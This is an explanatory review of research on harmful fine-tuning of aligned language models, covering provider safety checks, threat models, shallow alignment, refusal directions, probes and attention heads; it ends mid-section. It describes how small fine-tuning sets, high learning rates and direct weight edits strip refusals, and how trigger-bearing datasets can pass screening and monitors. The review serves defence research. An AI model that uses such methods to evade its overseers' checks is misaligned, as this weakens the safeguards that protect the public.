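# Defending aligned language models against harmful fine-tuning through attention-head analysis and regularisation

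## Background: fine-tuning services, safety training and attention heads

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a language model on data that contains harmful requests paired with compliant answers. It weakens safety alignment, the training that makes a model refuse such requests or answer them safely. The problem is most serious for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, and the company trains its own aligned model on them and hosts the result. Some defences filter the customer's data, and others change how the training runs. Some researchers look for the attention heads (small units that move information between words) involved in refusing or complying. Others add a regulariser, a penalty in the training objective that discourages unwanted changes. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines these last two approaches by computing one statistic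 for every attention head and penalising it while the model learns the customer's task.

Qi and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. A Stanford HAI (2024) policy brief reports that they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for $0.20, and that the model then became more receptive to requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, neither of which appeared in the new training data. The researchers took the breadth of the effect as a sign that fine-tuning had removed a general safeguard rather than taught the model particular new behaviours.

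### Fine-tuning, alignment and adapters

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, so that the answers in a set of examples become more probable. Each example pairs a prompt x with a target answer y of T tokens. The usual objective is the cross-entropy loss:

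L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the sum, compared with 4.61 at a probability of 0.01. An optimiser calculates how L changes with each weight and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L. The learning rate sets the size of the step. One pass through the data is called an epoch.

Safety alignment often uses the same procedure. The provider pairs harmful prompts with safe answers, usually refusals, and minimises the cross-entropy on those pairs. Many providers also train on human preferences between answers. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a laboratory version of the whole pipeline. The researchers trained the unaligned version of Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000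 safety examples for 50 epochs, until the loss on them was almost zero. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 customer examples for 20 epochs, with a learning rate one hundredth as high.

The formula for L does not distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer. If the customer's data contains a compliant answer to a harmful request, the optimiser raises the probability of that answer, just as it raised the probability of a refusal during safety training. Any preference for safe behaviour has to come from somewhere else, such as the choice of data or an extra term in the loss.

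Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning updates about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 (B has eight columns and A has eight rows) trains 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

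Commercial services tend to use adapters. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* states that the company uses LoRA, and Google Cloud lets customers of its Gemini models choose an adapter size. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* also lists full fine-tuning for some open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In research, Huang and colleagues used LoRA because it is light enough for a large service, whereas Liu and colleagues updated all parameters in every experiment. Surgery's results therefore come from a form of training that Microsoft's customers do not get, and it is an open question how far they apply to adapters.

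### Who offers fine-tuning, and what they check

OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning platform that Qi and colleagues attacked, according to a notice in its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. Organisations that had never used the platform lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running until their base models retire, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's published schedule.

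Microsoft and Google still sell fine-tuning services. The May 2026 version of Microsoft's guide lists several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, alongside open models such as Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives instructions for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Microsoft is the most explicit about safety checks, and its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two. Before training, an automatic screen checks the uploaded data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, and the job fails if the content exceeds a set severity. After training, Microsoft tests the tuned model in a simulated conversation and blocks deployment if it gives harmful answers too often. Customers cannot change the thresholds. That page is undated and lists older models, but the newer guide also mentions safety evaluations before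 a customer can deploy a checkpoint from a paused job. Google's instructions describe an optional evaluation after tuning, with metrics for qualities such as fluency.

Judging by complaints on its developer forum, OpenAI's customers have faced similar checks. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user reports that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe although its content was clean. Another, in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, says that the same dataset and settings first produced a model that passed the safety evaluations and later produced one that failed. These are anecdotes from annoyed customers, but they suggest that a provider turns away legitimate users when it tightens its filters.

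A determined attacker can also get past such checks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a dataset may look entirely harmless, and that the tuned model may behave well in testing and reveal dangerous abilities only when it meets a trigger known to the attacker. Screening the data is not enough by itself. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data that had passed a monitor still made a small research model misaligned.

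### The threat model

Most research on defences assumes a setting formalised by Huang and colleagues, in which a customer uploads n examples. A share p of them, called the harmful ratio, pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers, and the rest come from an ordinary task. Liu and colleagues use n = 1,000 and p = 0.1 by default, so 100 of the examples are harmful. Setting p to zero gives ordinary customisation, which can itself make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

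The customer controls only the data. The provider controls the training algorithm and its settings, and may filter or alter the uploaded data. It also keeps an alignment dataset, which pairs harmful prompts with safe answers, and a harmful dataset, which pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers. Huang and colleagues add that the provider's harmful examples must differ from the attacker's, since a defence would be pointless if the provider already had the attack data.

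Huang and colleagues think the more common case in this model is a customer who gathered bad examples by accident and had no way to filter them out. The malicious customer in their account wants to frame the provider. The provider has trouble denying responsibility for the harmful answers because they come from its own servers.

Liu and colleagues also assume the worst case, in which the provider cannot separate the harmful examples from the benign ones. Their experiments only approximate this case. They mix overtly harmful question-and-answer pairs from a public safety dataset with benign data such as school mathematics problems, and a filter like Microsoft's would probably catch many of the harmful pairs. The experiments show what harmful examples do to a model once they are in the training set, but provide little evidence about examples subtle enough to pass a good filter.

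Huang and colleagues also assume that customers have no say over training settings, but Microsoft lets them set the batch size, the learning rate and the number of epochs, and Google has similar options. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, without any defence, the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts rose with the learning rate, from 14.8% at 5e-7 to 27.6% at 5e-6 and 43.2% at 5e-5. The highest rate also severely degraded the model's performance on the benign task, but an attacker who only wants harmful answers may not mind. A provider could cap the learning rate that customers can choose.

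Surgery and similar methods protect a hosted service, but not against private fine-tuning of open weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who can only upload data and observe outputs from attackers who can read and modify the parameters directly. Anyone who downloads an open model is in the second group and can choose the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps, and leave out the regulariser. This applies to the open models on Microsoft's and Google's lists too, since a customer whom the host turns away can train a copy elsewhere.

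### Before, during and after the customer's training

Researchers sort defences by when the provider applies them. In an alignment-stage defence, the provider trains the model before the customer's data arrives, so that later harmful examples shift it less, and does this once for all customers. Because the protection is in the weights, this is the only kind of defence that could also hinder someone who downloads them.

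Fine-tuning-stage defences, such as Surgery, act while the model trains on the user's uploaded data. Some keep the model close to its aligned starting point, and others try to detect harmful examples or tokens and prevent the model from learning them. The provider has to run these defences on every fine-tuning job, so their time and memory overhead matters more than that of a defence that runs once.

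Post-fine-tuning defences repair the model after the customer's training has finished. Huang and colleagues give two reasons why providers usually do not consider rerunning the whole safety alignment. Alignment datasets are large, so repeating the process for every customer is expensive, and the extra training may damage the skill that the customer paid for. Defences at this stage are designed to be cheaper or more targeted.

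A provider can combine defences from different stages, and there is some reason to do so. Li and colleagues tested attacks and defences from different phases against each other and found that a defence built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. Some of their attacks, such as tampering with weights, fall outside the upload-only threat model, so the finding is only loosely relevant to a service where the customer supplies only data.

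### Scores and datasets

A defence has to keep the model safe and still let it learn the customer's task, so it is evaluated on two measures. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to harmful test prompts that a classifier labels unsafe, so lower is safer. Fine-tuning accuracy is the percentage of test items from the customer's task that the model gets right. Neither means much alone, because a model that refused every request would have a harmful score of zero but get none of the task items right.

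Liu and colleagues' undefended baseline shows that a model can become more harmful while its task accuracy falls only slightly. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 mathematics examples. With no harmful data, the harmful score was 15.1 and the accuracy was 67.2%. With a tenth of the data harmful, the harmful score rose to 27.6, while accuracy fell only to 64.7%. A provider that monitored only accuracy would notice very little. Because the harmful score was 15.1 even without harmful data, a score of 15 after an attack may mean that the attack added almost nothing.

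The standard source of harmful material is BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. It comes with a moderation classifier that most papers in this area use to compute the harmful score, though other judges can disagree with it. Liu and colleagues use RepNoise-Refusal, which builds on BeaverTails by adding refusals. HarmBench and SorryBench are separate sources of harmful test prompts. The customer's task usually comes from one of a few public benchmarks. In SST2, the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In AGNEWS, it identifies the topic of a news article. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems.

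Liu and colleagues rely heavily on BeaverTails. They draw both the simulated attack and the defender's own harmful examples from RepNoise-Refusal, and compute their main harmful score on BeaverTails test prompts. The individual examples may differ, but their similar style and topics give the defender a better picture of the attack than a real provider would have. Results on HarmBench and SorryBench reduce this concern only for testing, because the training attack stays the same.

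### What an attention head computes

Liu and colleagues compute their statistic from attention heads. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a vector for each token, called its hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, followed by a network that processes each token separately. Llama3-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads.

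A head has four learned matrices: Q, K, V and O. From the hidden state xᵢ of token i it computes a query qᵢ = Qxᵢ, and from every token j up to and including i it computes a key kⱼ = Kxⱼ and a value vⱼ = Vxⱼ. The match between query and key determines how much token i draws on token j:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), with m running from 1 to i

Here d is the length of the query vector. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by O, and adds the result to the hidden state:

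xᵢ ← xᵢ + O Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

(Real models also rescale the hidden state before this step, and the other heads in the layer add their own outputs to the same sum.)

Suppose a text has three tokens: a start marker, "pick" and "locks". Let d = 4, and let the query of "locks" be (2, 0, 1, 0). The keys are (1, 0, 2, 0) for the start marker, (0, 3, 0, 1) for "pick" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "locks", so their dot products with the query are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 0 and 1, whose exponentials are 7.39, 1.00 and 2.72. Dividing these by their sum, 11.11, gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

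Suppose the three values, after multiplication by O, are (0.1, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4). The head contributes their weighted sum, (0.58, 1.07). If the hidden state of "locks" was (2.00, −1.00), adding this gives (2.58, 0.07).

Two-thirds of the attention in this example goes to the start marker, which carries almost no meaning. Real heads often attend heavily to such a token, which researchers call an attention sink. Fine-tuning can change which tokens a head attends to, by altering Q and K, and what the head adds to the hidden state from those tokens, by altering V and O. Two heads with identical attention weights can therefore have different effects on the model's answer, and a statistic that uses only the attention weights cannot distinguish them.

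### Ablation, patching and probes

Researchers have three common ways to test whether a head matters for some behaviour. One is ablation, which switches a component off. In the example, setting the head's output to zero leaves the hidden state of "locks" at (2.00, −1.00), and the later layers work from that vector. If the model refuses less often afterwards, the head was contributing to refusal, at least under those conditions. Liu and colleagues ablate heads in this way. However, an output of exactly zero may never occur in normal use, so the resulting damage may have little to do with the behaviour under study. Other heads can also compensate for the missing one and hide its role.

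Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run of the same model, or from another model of the same shape. Suppose the head adds (−0.40, 0.30) when the third token is "apples". Copying that output into the run on "locks" gives a hidden state of (1.60, −0.70). If the model now answers as though the request were harmless, the refusal depended on something in the head's original output. For fine-tuning, a natural test is to copy activations from the aligned model into the tuned one and see whether refusals return. Patched values are at least ones that the component really produces, though they can still be inconsistent with the other activations in the new run.

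A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states, without changing the model, to predict a label such as whether a request is harmful. For a hidden state x, it computes w · x + b, with learned w and b, and predicts "harmful" if the result is above zero. With w = (0.5, 1) and b = −1, the hidden state (2.58, 0.07) scores 0.36 and is classified as harmful, while the ablated state (2.00, −1.00) scores −1.00 and is not. High accuracy on new examples means that the information is present at that layer in a form that is easy to read out. The model may still not use it, so a fine-tuned model could answer every harmful request even if a probe detects them all.

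## How fine-tuning erodes refusal

Refusal depends on a model's hidden states differing between harmful and harmless requests, and on that difference making a refusal more probable than a compliant answer. Fine-tuning could damage either. The model may lose its recognition of harm, so that its hidden states no longer separate the two kinds of request, or it may still separate them but comply anyway because the link from recognition to refusal is broken. The harmful score can be the same in both cases.

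To distinguish these cases, a researcher can train a linear probe on the aligned model's hidden states and apply it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model. The probe will give harmful and harmless requests similar scores if recognition is gone, but will still separate them if only the link between recognition and refusal is broken, even though the model now answers most of the harmful ones. Retraining the probe on the fine-tuned model would be a weaker test, because the new probe could pick up information in a form that the aligned model never used.

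A model that can no longer recognise harmful requests has to relearn which requests are harmful. If fine-tuning has only broken the link between recognition and refusal, a handful of examples might restore it.

Evidence suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), pushing hidden states along a harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along a refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' internal judgement of the request.

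Most of the studies below examine either harmful or benign fine-tuning, and a result for one may not hold for the other. The studies also use different judges and test prompts, so their harmful scores are comparable only within a paper.

### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the base model, which had received no safety training. Its harmfulness score was 68.6 when it wrote its own opening and 2.1 when the answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had learned in pre-training that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training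 can therefore get good results by doing little more than making a refusal opening likely.

Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token on harmful answers. The models' predictions differed most at the first few positions and much less later on. The aligned model also readily continued harmful answers that had already been started. Its harmful score was 42.1 when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 56.1 when the first 20 were.

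The loss function helps explain why a few training steps can undo this. The probability of a harmful answer h to a prompt x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂ … h_T | x, h₁)

Suppose safety training has pushed the first factor close to zero and hardly touched the second. The whole answer is then very improbable, but raising the first factor is enough to bring it back. Cross-entropy training pushes hardest exactly there. If z_y is the target token's score before the softmax and p_y its probability afterwards, the slope of the loss is

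∂(−log p_y) / ∂z_y = p_y − 1

If the harmful answer starts with "Sure" and the aligned model gives that token a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9 and the slope is −0.999. A later token might already have a probability of 0.8, because the harmful text before it makes it likely. Its loss is 0.22 and its slope is only −0.2.

The probability of "Sure" rises slowly at first and then very fast. If each fine-tuning step raises its log-odds by 2 (an arbitrary figure), the probability goes from 0.001 to 0.007, 0.05, 0.29 and then 0.75. After the fourth step, the model usually starts its response with "Sure", and safety training did little to suppress the text that follows.

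Real training changes shared weights rather than single scores, but Qi and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The harmful score rose from 1.5 to 22.4 after two steps, 76.4 after four and 87.9 after six. The loss, the gradients and the change in the model's predictions were all largest at the first few tokens. With a loss that keeps those tokens close to their original probabilities (Constrained SFT), the same kind of attack reached a harmful score of only 4.6.

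Deepening the alignment before fine-tuning worked less well. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 256 safety examples, about half of which opened with part of a harmful answer, then switched to a refusal. When the model's answer was started with five harmful tokens, this training reduced the harmful score from 42.1 to 2.8. Harmful fine-tuning still broke the model, although in several cases it did less damage. Shallow alignment makes the attack quick, but it can't be the only reason the attack works. The loss applies to every token in the training answers, so it can weaken deeper alignment too.

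The account also fails if it is limited to the first token. In a *GradShield* (2026) experiment, every harmful training answer began with "I can help with this", so its first token was the same as in a typical refusal. The attack success rate still rose from 4% to 100%. This does not contradict the broader claim about the first few tokens, because the next few tokens were quite unlike a refusal.

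The training method partly determines how far into a response the alignment extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a staged version. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe response, the staged version suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one. The paper links this to better resistance to prefilled answers, which are a different threat from fine-tuning.

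Qi and colleagues' evidence on benign data is more mixed. Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score rose from 1.5 to 23.4 after training on dialogue summaries and 15.4 on database queries, but only to 3.3 on GSM8K. The score of Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT stayed below 3 on all three datasets. Gemma's alignment also looked shallow in the token-by-token comparison, so shallowness alone does not predict which models benign fine-tuning will make less safe.

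### The refusal direction and its drift

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the hidden states. They ran each chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the hidden states of each group at a given layer and token position. The difference between the two averages is a candidate refusal direction:

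r = (mean over harmful instructions) − (mean over harmless instructions)

They computed a candidate for every layer and for each of the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, and kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. Writing r̂ for the same vector scaled to length one, they changed a hidden state x in two ways:

ablation: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

addition: x′ = x + r

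For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then r̂ · x = 2 and ablation gives (0.8, −0.6). This removes the component of x along r̂ and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged.

The team tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction at every layer and token made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

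Anyone who holds the weights can make the ablation permanent by removing r̂ from every matrix that writes to the hidden state. This requires no training and no harmful examples. On HarmBench, the edited Qwen 7B had a harmful score of 79.2. Llama-2 7B scored 79.9 without its default system prompt, but only 22.6 with it. That prompt contains safety guidelines, though Arditi and colleagues suspect that its wording does not fully explain the difference.

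In later work, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differ. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals about missing abilities. But steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, so a single direction is still a workable summary of the behaviour, even if it is not the whole mechanism.

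*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) helps explain why refusal is so easy to remove. It finds that post-training largely creates the refusal mechanism, which has only a weak precursor beforehand, and that the mechanism is nearly orthogonal to the model's representations of moral content. An edit can therefore remove refusal and leave the model's comprehension in place.

Arditi's interventions show that this direction can control refusal, but fine-tuning might damage refusal in some other way. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models for ten epochs on benign logical reasoning and general dialogue data. At each checkpoint, they recomputed the direction and measured its cosine similarity to the original, where 1 means no change. The direction drifted in all three models, moving most during the first epoch,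 and it drifted strongly in the deeper layers throughout.

Du and colleagues suspect that this drift is one cause of the lost refusals. Their evidence is that penalising movement along the original direction reduced both the drift and the harm. But the penalty also restrains the hidden states in general, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reducing the drift from the effect of changing the model less. A recomputed direction can also turn without any loss of refusal, as long as the later layers still respond to it.

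### Refusal outweighed by compliance

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied only benign fine-tuning, using Alpaca and Dolly, two public instruction sets of everyday requests and answers. They describe the problem as one of routing, in which the model still has the information it needs to refuse, but this information no longer determines the answer.

Full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples raised the harmful score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2 to 75.4, and that of a version with extra safety training on about 10,000 examples from 0 to 59.6. The harmful score still rose above 50 when Guo and colleagues used either of two methods to pick the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, even though earlier work had attributed the loss of refusal to benign examples with conflicting gradients.

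Fine-tuning with adapters did much less damage at first. With LoRA, the harmful score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 2.4 after 100 examples and 44.8 after 5,000. At least with these settings, a customer of a service that uses adapters would need more benign data to do comparable damage.

To see how fine-tuning had changed the model internally, Guo and colleagues converted the hidden state at the position where the answer begins into next-token scores at each layer, as if that layer were the last. They then subtracted the highest score among compliance tokens such as "Sure" from the highest score among refusal tokens. In the aligned model, this margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal was still present, and its score rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

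They also copied hidden states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at that position, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. A high figure was almost guaranteed, because only a normalisation step and one matrix lie between the final state and the token scores. Copying that state would produce nearly the aligned model's scores wherever the damage began, so the result is not strong evidence that the damage sits in the final layer. The results at earlier layers are more informative. Copies made there restored less of the margin, so the layers after them, or the other tokens those layers drew on, moved the model back towards compliance.

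Guo and colleagues' other evidence that the cause lies late in the network is curvature, roughly how sharply the probability of a refusal can change when the weights change slightly. They estimated it from the gradients of the log-probability of refusals. After training on 100 benign examples, curvature in the last layer's MLP (the per-token network that follows attention) was 11.2 times as high as before. The corresponding figure for a science quiz was 1.2. They conclude that benign training makes the last part of the refusal pathway fragile.

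The increase could also be a result of the loss of refusal. The slope formula above implies that gradients grow when the target becomes improbable, and refusals had just become improbable, whereas accuracy on the quiz had fallen only moderately. This would not explain why curvature rose in the last layers and kept falling in the middle ones, so the late MLPs may well differ in some particular way. But the measurement does not establish that they caused the loss of refusal.

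In the repair experiments, ten safety examples brought the harmful score back to zero after the 100-example fine-tune, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples. Ten examples seem too few to reteach a model which requests are harmful.

Starting the answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" also helped without further training, cutting the harmful score from 59.6 to 2.1 in the model with 10,000 safety examples. Guo and colleagues take this as a further sign that the safety representations survived. It is weak evidence, because a similar prefix also made Qi's base model, which had no safety training, behave safely.

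### A frozen probe in 138 fine-tuned models

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether benign data erases a model's recognition of harm. The team fine-tuned 138 versions of eight chat models from five families, with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. They used LoRA for 120 of these, training each model on five benign datasets with three random seeds per dataset. The other 18 were full fine-tunes of two of the models. Each run used 200 steps with eight examples per step.

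For every aligned model, they fitted linear probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested them on another 288 of each. The probes used hidden states from two positions. The first is the last token of the request, when the model has just processed everything the user asked. The second is the last of the few template tokens that then start the assistant's turn, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

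The choice of benign data made a large difference. A fine-tune counted as weakening refusal if it raised the harmful score by at least ten points. In the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, by a median of 22 points. Dolly weakened it in 18 runs and a set of coding instructions in 15. Medical exam questions never weakened it, and GSM8K did so in only one model. GSM8K is also the benign task in Liu and colleagues' Surgery experiments, described earlier, so those experiments provide little evidence about the kinds of benign data that do the most damage.

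At the request's last token, the frozen probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well in the fine-tuned models as in the aligned ones. The AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was at least 99.87% in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

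Because the AUROC was so close to its maximum, Cao and colleagues also measured how far apart the two groups were. They divided the difference between the groups' mean scores by the spread within the groups, and compared the result with the aligned model's. A retention of 1 means that nothing changed. The medians were:

| What the probe reads | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal kept | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal kept |
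|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state, retrained probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Hidden state, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Attention output | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| MLP output | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Control: length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the template's last token, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, which had not moved. The more the harmful score had risen, the less separation remained between the two groups (a rank correlation of −0.87 across all the fine-tunes). The pattern also held for individual requests. On a scale from 0 for the average harmless request to 1 for the average harmful one, requests that a weakened model complied with had a median of 0.39 at this token, while those it still refused had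 a median of 0.62. At the end of the request, before the template, those it complied with were still at 0.95.

The control in the last row shows that fine-tuning disturbs the template's last token in general, which is unsurprising because the training acts directly on the answer that starts there. But the length probe tracked refusal much less closely. Even the readout at the request lost a little on the requests from other sources, which is a reason for some caution. The near-perfect scores on the main test are partly due to its harmful and harmless requests coming from different datasets.

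The study fits well with work on the refusal direction, which Arditi's team usually extracted at this same template token. When that direction was taken from the aligned model and held fixed, it kept a median of 43% of its separation in the fine-tuned models with weakened refusal and 88% in the others. This result links the change to lost refusals more closely than Du's cosines do.

The probe results therefore suggest that a model fine-tuned on benign data still recognises harmful requests, but that the link between recognition and refusal is broken. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the shift at the template token causes the loss of refusal, and the two might only occur together.

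### What harmful data changes

Harmful fine-tuning might well do deeper damage, because it trains the model directly on the behaviour that safety training suppressed. An early study, *No Two Devils Alike*, suggested that it does. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) divided refusal into three stages: recognising a harmful instruction, starting the answer with a refusal, and completing the answer safely. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with two small datasets, one of ten harmful requests with compliant answers and one of ten identity-shifting examples, which train the model to present itself as an obedient assistant and to open its answers in that role. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from about 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

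Leong and colleagues applied probes from the aligned model to each attacked model. After identity shifting, the probes performed about as well as before. After training on harmful examples, they still worked in the middle layers but got much worse beyond layer 19 of 32. They concluded that explicit harmful data disrupts the recognition stage and that identity shifting does not.

Cao's results suggest that the drop in the upper layers could instead reflect a broken link between recognising harm and refusing. Leong's team read the hidden states at the last token of the input, where later work finds something closer to the model's inclination to refuse. The good probe results in the middle layers also support this interpretation. Cao and colleagues note that Zhao's group measured the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction after harmful fine-tuning and found it almost unchanged.

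The attacks differed in the later stages. Explicit harmful examples lowered the scores of common refusal openings such as "Sorry" about twice as much as identity shifting did, while identity shifting did more damage to the completion of refusals. When Leong and colleagues started the attacked models' answers with up to 50 tokens of a genuine refusal, the models still gave unsafe answers about half as often as with no prefix. Guo's benignly tuned model with 10,000 safety examples recovered almost completely with a short phrase. The comparison is rough because the models and test prompts differ, but it suggests that harmful data can damage more than the first few tokens of a refusal.

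*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about a layer-freezing defence, includes a larger test of harmful data. The researchers fine-tuned six aligned models from four families on 100 harmful examples, which removed almost all refusals, and then applied frozen probes at the end of the template. The ranking of requests by harmfulness largely survived, with AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995 across models, depths and seeds. However, scores had shifted past the aligned model's threshold for separating harmful from harmless requests. Accuracy at that threshold was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 measurements, not far above guessing.

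Lee and colleagues add two comparisons that make the surviving ranking less impressive. A classifier that used only the words in a request scored about 0.84. Base models with no safety training separated the requests nearly as well as their aligned versions (0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976). Recognition comes mostly from pre-training, so finding it intact after an attack does not mean that any of the safety training survived.

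### Attention heads and MLP layers

The accounts mostly agree that fine-tuning does little to the model's ability to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and that the damage appears around the point where the answer starts. This is well supported for benign fine-tuning data. For harmful data, the evidence covers fewer models, and some of it comes from the template token, where recognition and the inclination to refuse are hard to tell apart. The direction of causation is less settled for both kinds of data. Only the experiments that constrained training or repaired the model changed the outcome, and none of them isolates a specific component.

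None of these accounts gives attention heads a special role in the damage. Arditi's weight edit changes attention and MLP matrices in the same way, and Guo's curvature result points to late MLPs. In Leong's experiments, the last MLP layer contributed most to the change in the first token, although attention above layer 23 also pushed the model towards compliance.

Work on intact models suggests that attention layers mainly detect harmfulness, while MLP layers mainly drive refusal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured how well a probe could read harmfulness from what each attention or MLP layer adds to the hidden state, and how far each addition favoured refusal tokens over compliance tokens. Harmfulness was easier to read from attention, especially in the early layers. In all 18 tuned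 models, the MLPs did more to favour refusal on harmful prompts, and most of that effect came from the last quarter of the network. Altering early attention changed the refusal score, but resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that change.

The balance also depends on how the model learned to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with three methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single attention head had the largest effect after ordinary supervised training, and it worked against refusal. After training on written reasoning about safety, an MLP layer had the largest effect. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs dominated under all three methods.

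In all 120 of those fine-tunes, Cao's LoRA adapters changed only the attention query, key, value and output matrices, leaving the MLP weights unchanged. Refusal still weakened in 66 of them, and in the runs where the team probed the layers' outputs, the MLP outputs lost the most separation. Changes to attention weights alone can therefore weaken refusal, even when the effect is easiest to see in the MLPs. Because the adapters covered every layer, the experiment doesn't show whether a few heads or hundreds were responsible.

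## What makes an attention head responsible for safety

Whether a few heads or hundreds are responsible for refusal depends on what "responsible" means. Researchers use it to mean that a head's activity correlates with refusal, that removing the head weakens refusal, that the head writes along the refusal direction, or that training changed the head. A head can meet one of these criteria without meeting another.

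Take a made-up model whose hidden states have two dimensions, with the refusal direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. The model refuses if the last token's hidden state has a component above 1 along r̂. Four heads matter here:

- Head A, in an early layer, detects harmful requests and writes (0.8, −0.6). This is perpendicular to r̂, so it adds nothing to refusal directly, but later heads read it.
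- Head B reads A's output and writes (0.9, 1.2), which has a component of 1.5 along r̂.
- Head C also reads A's output, but writes only if the component along r̂ is still below 1. It then adds 1.2.
- Head D attends strongly to harmful words, but its value vectors are close to zero, so it writes almost nothing.

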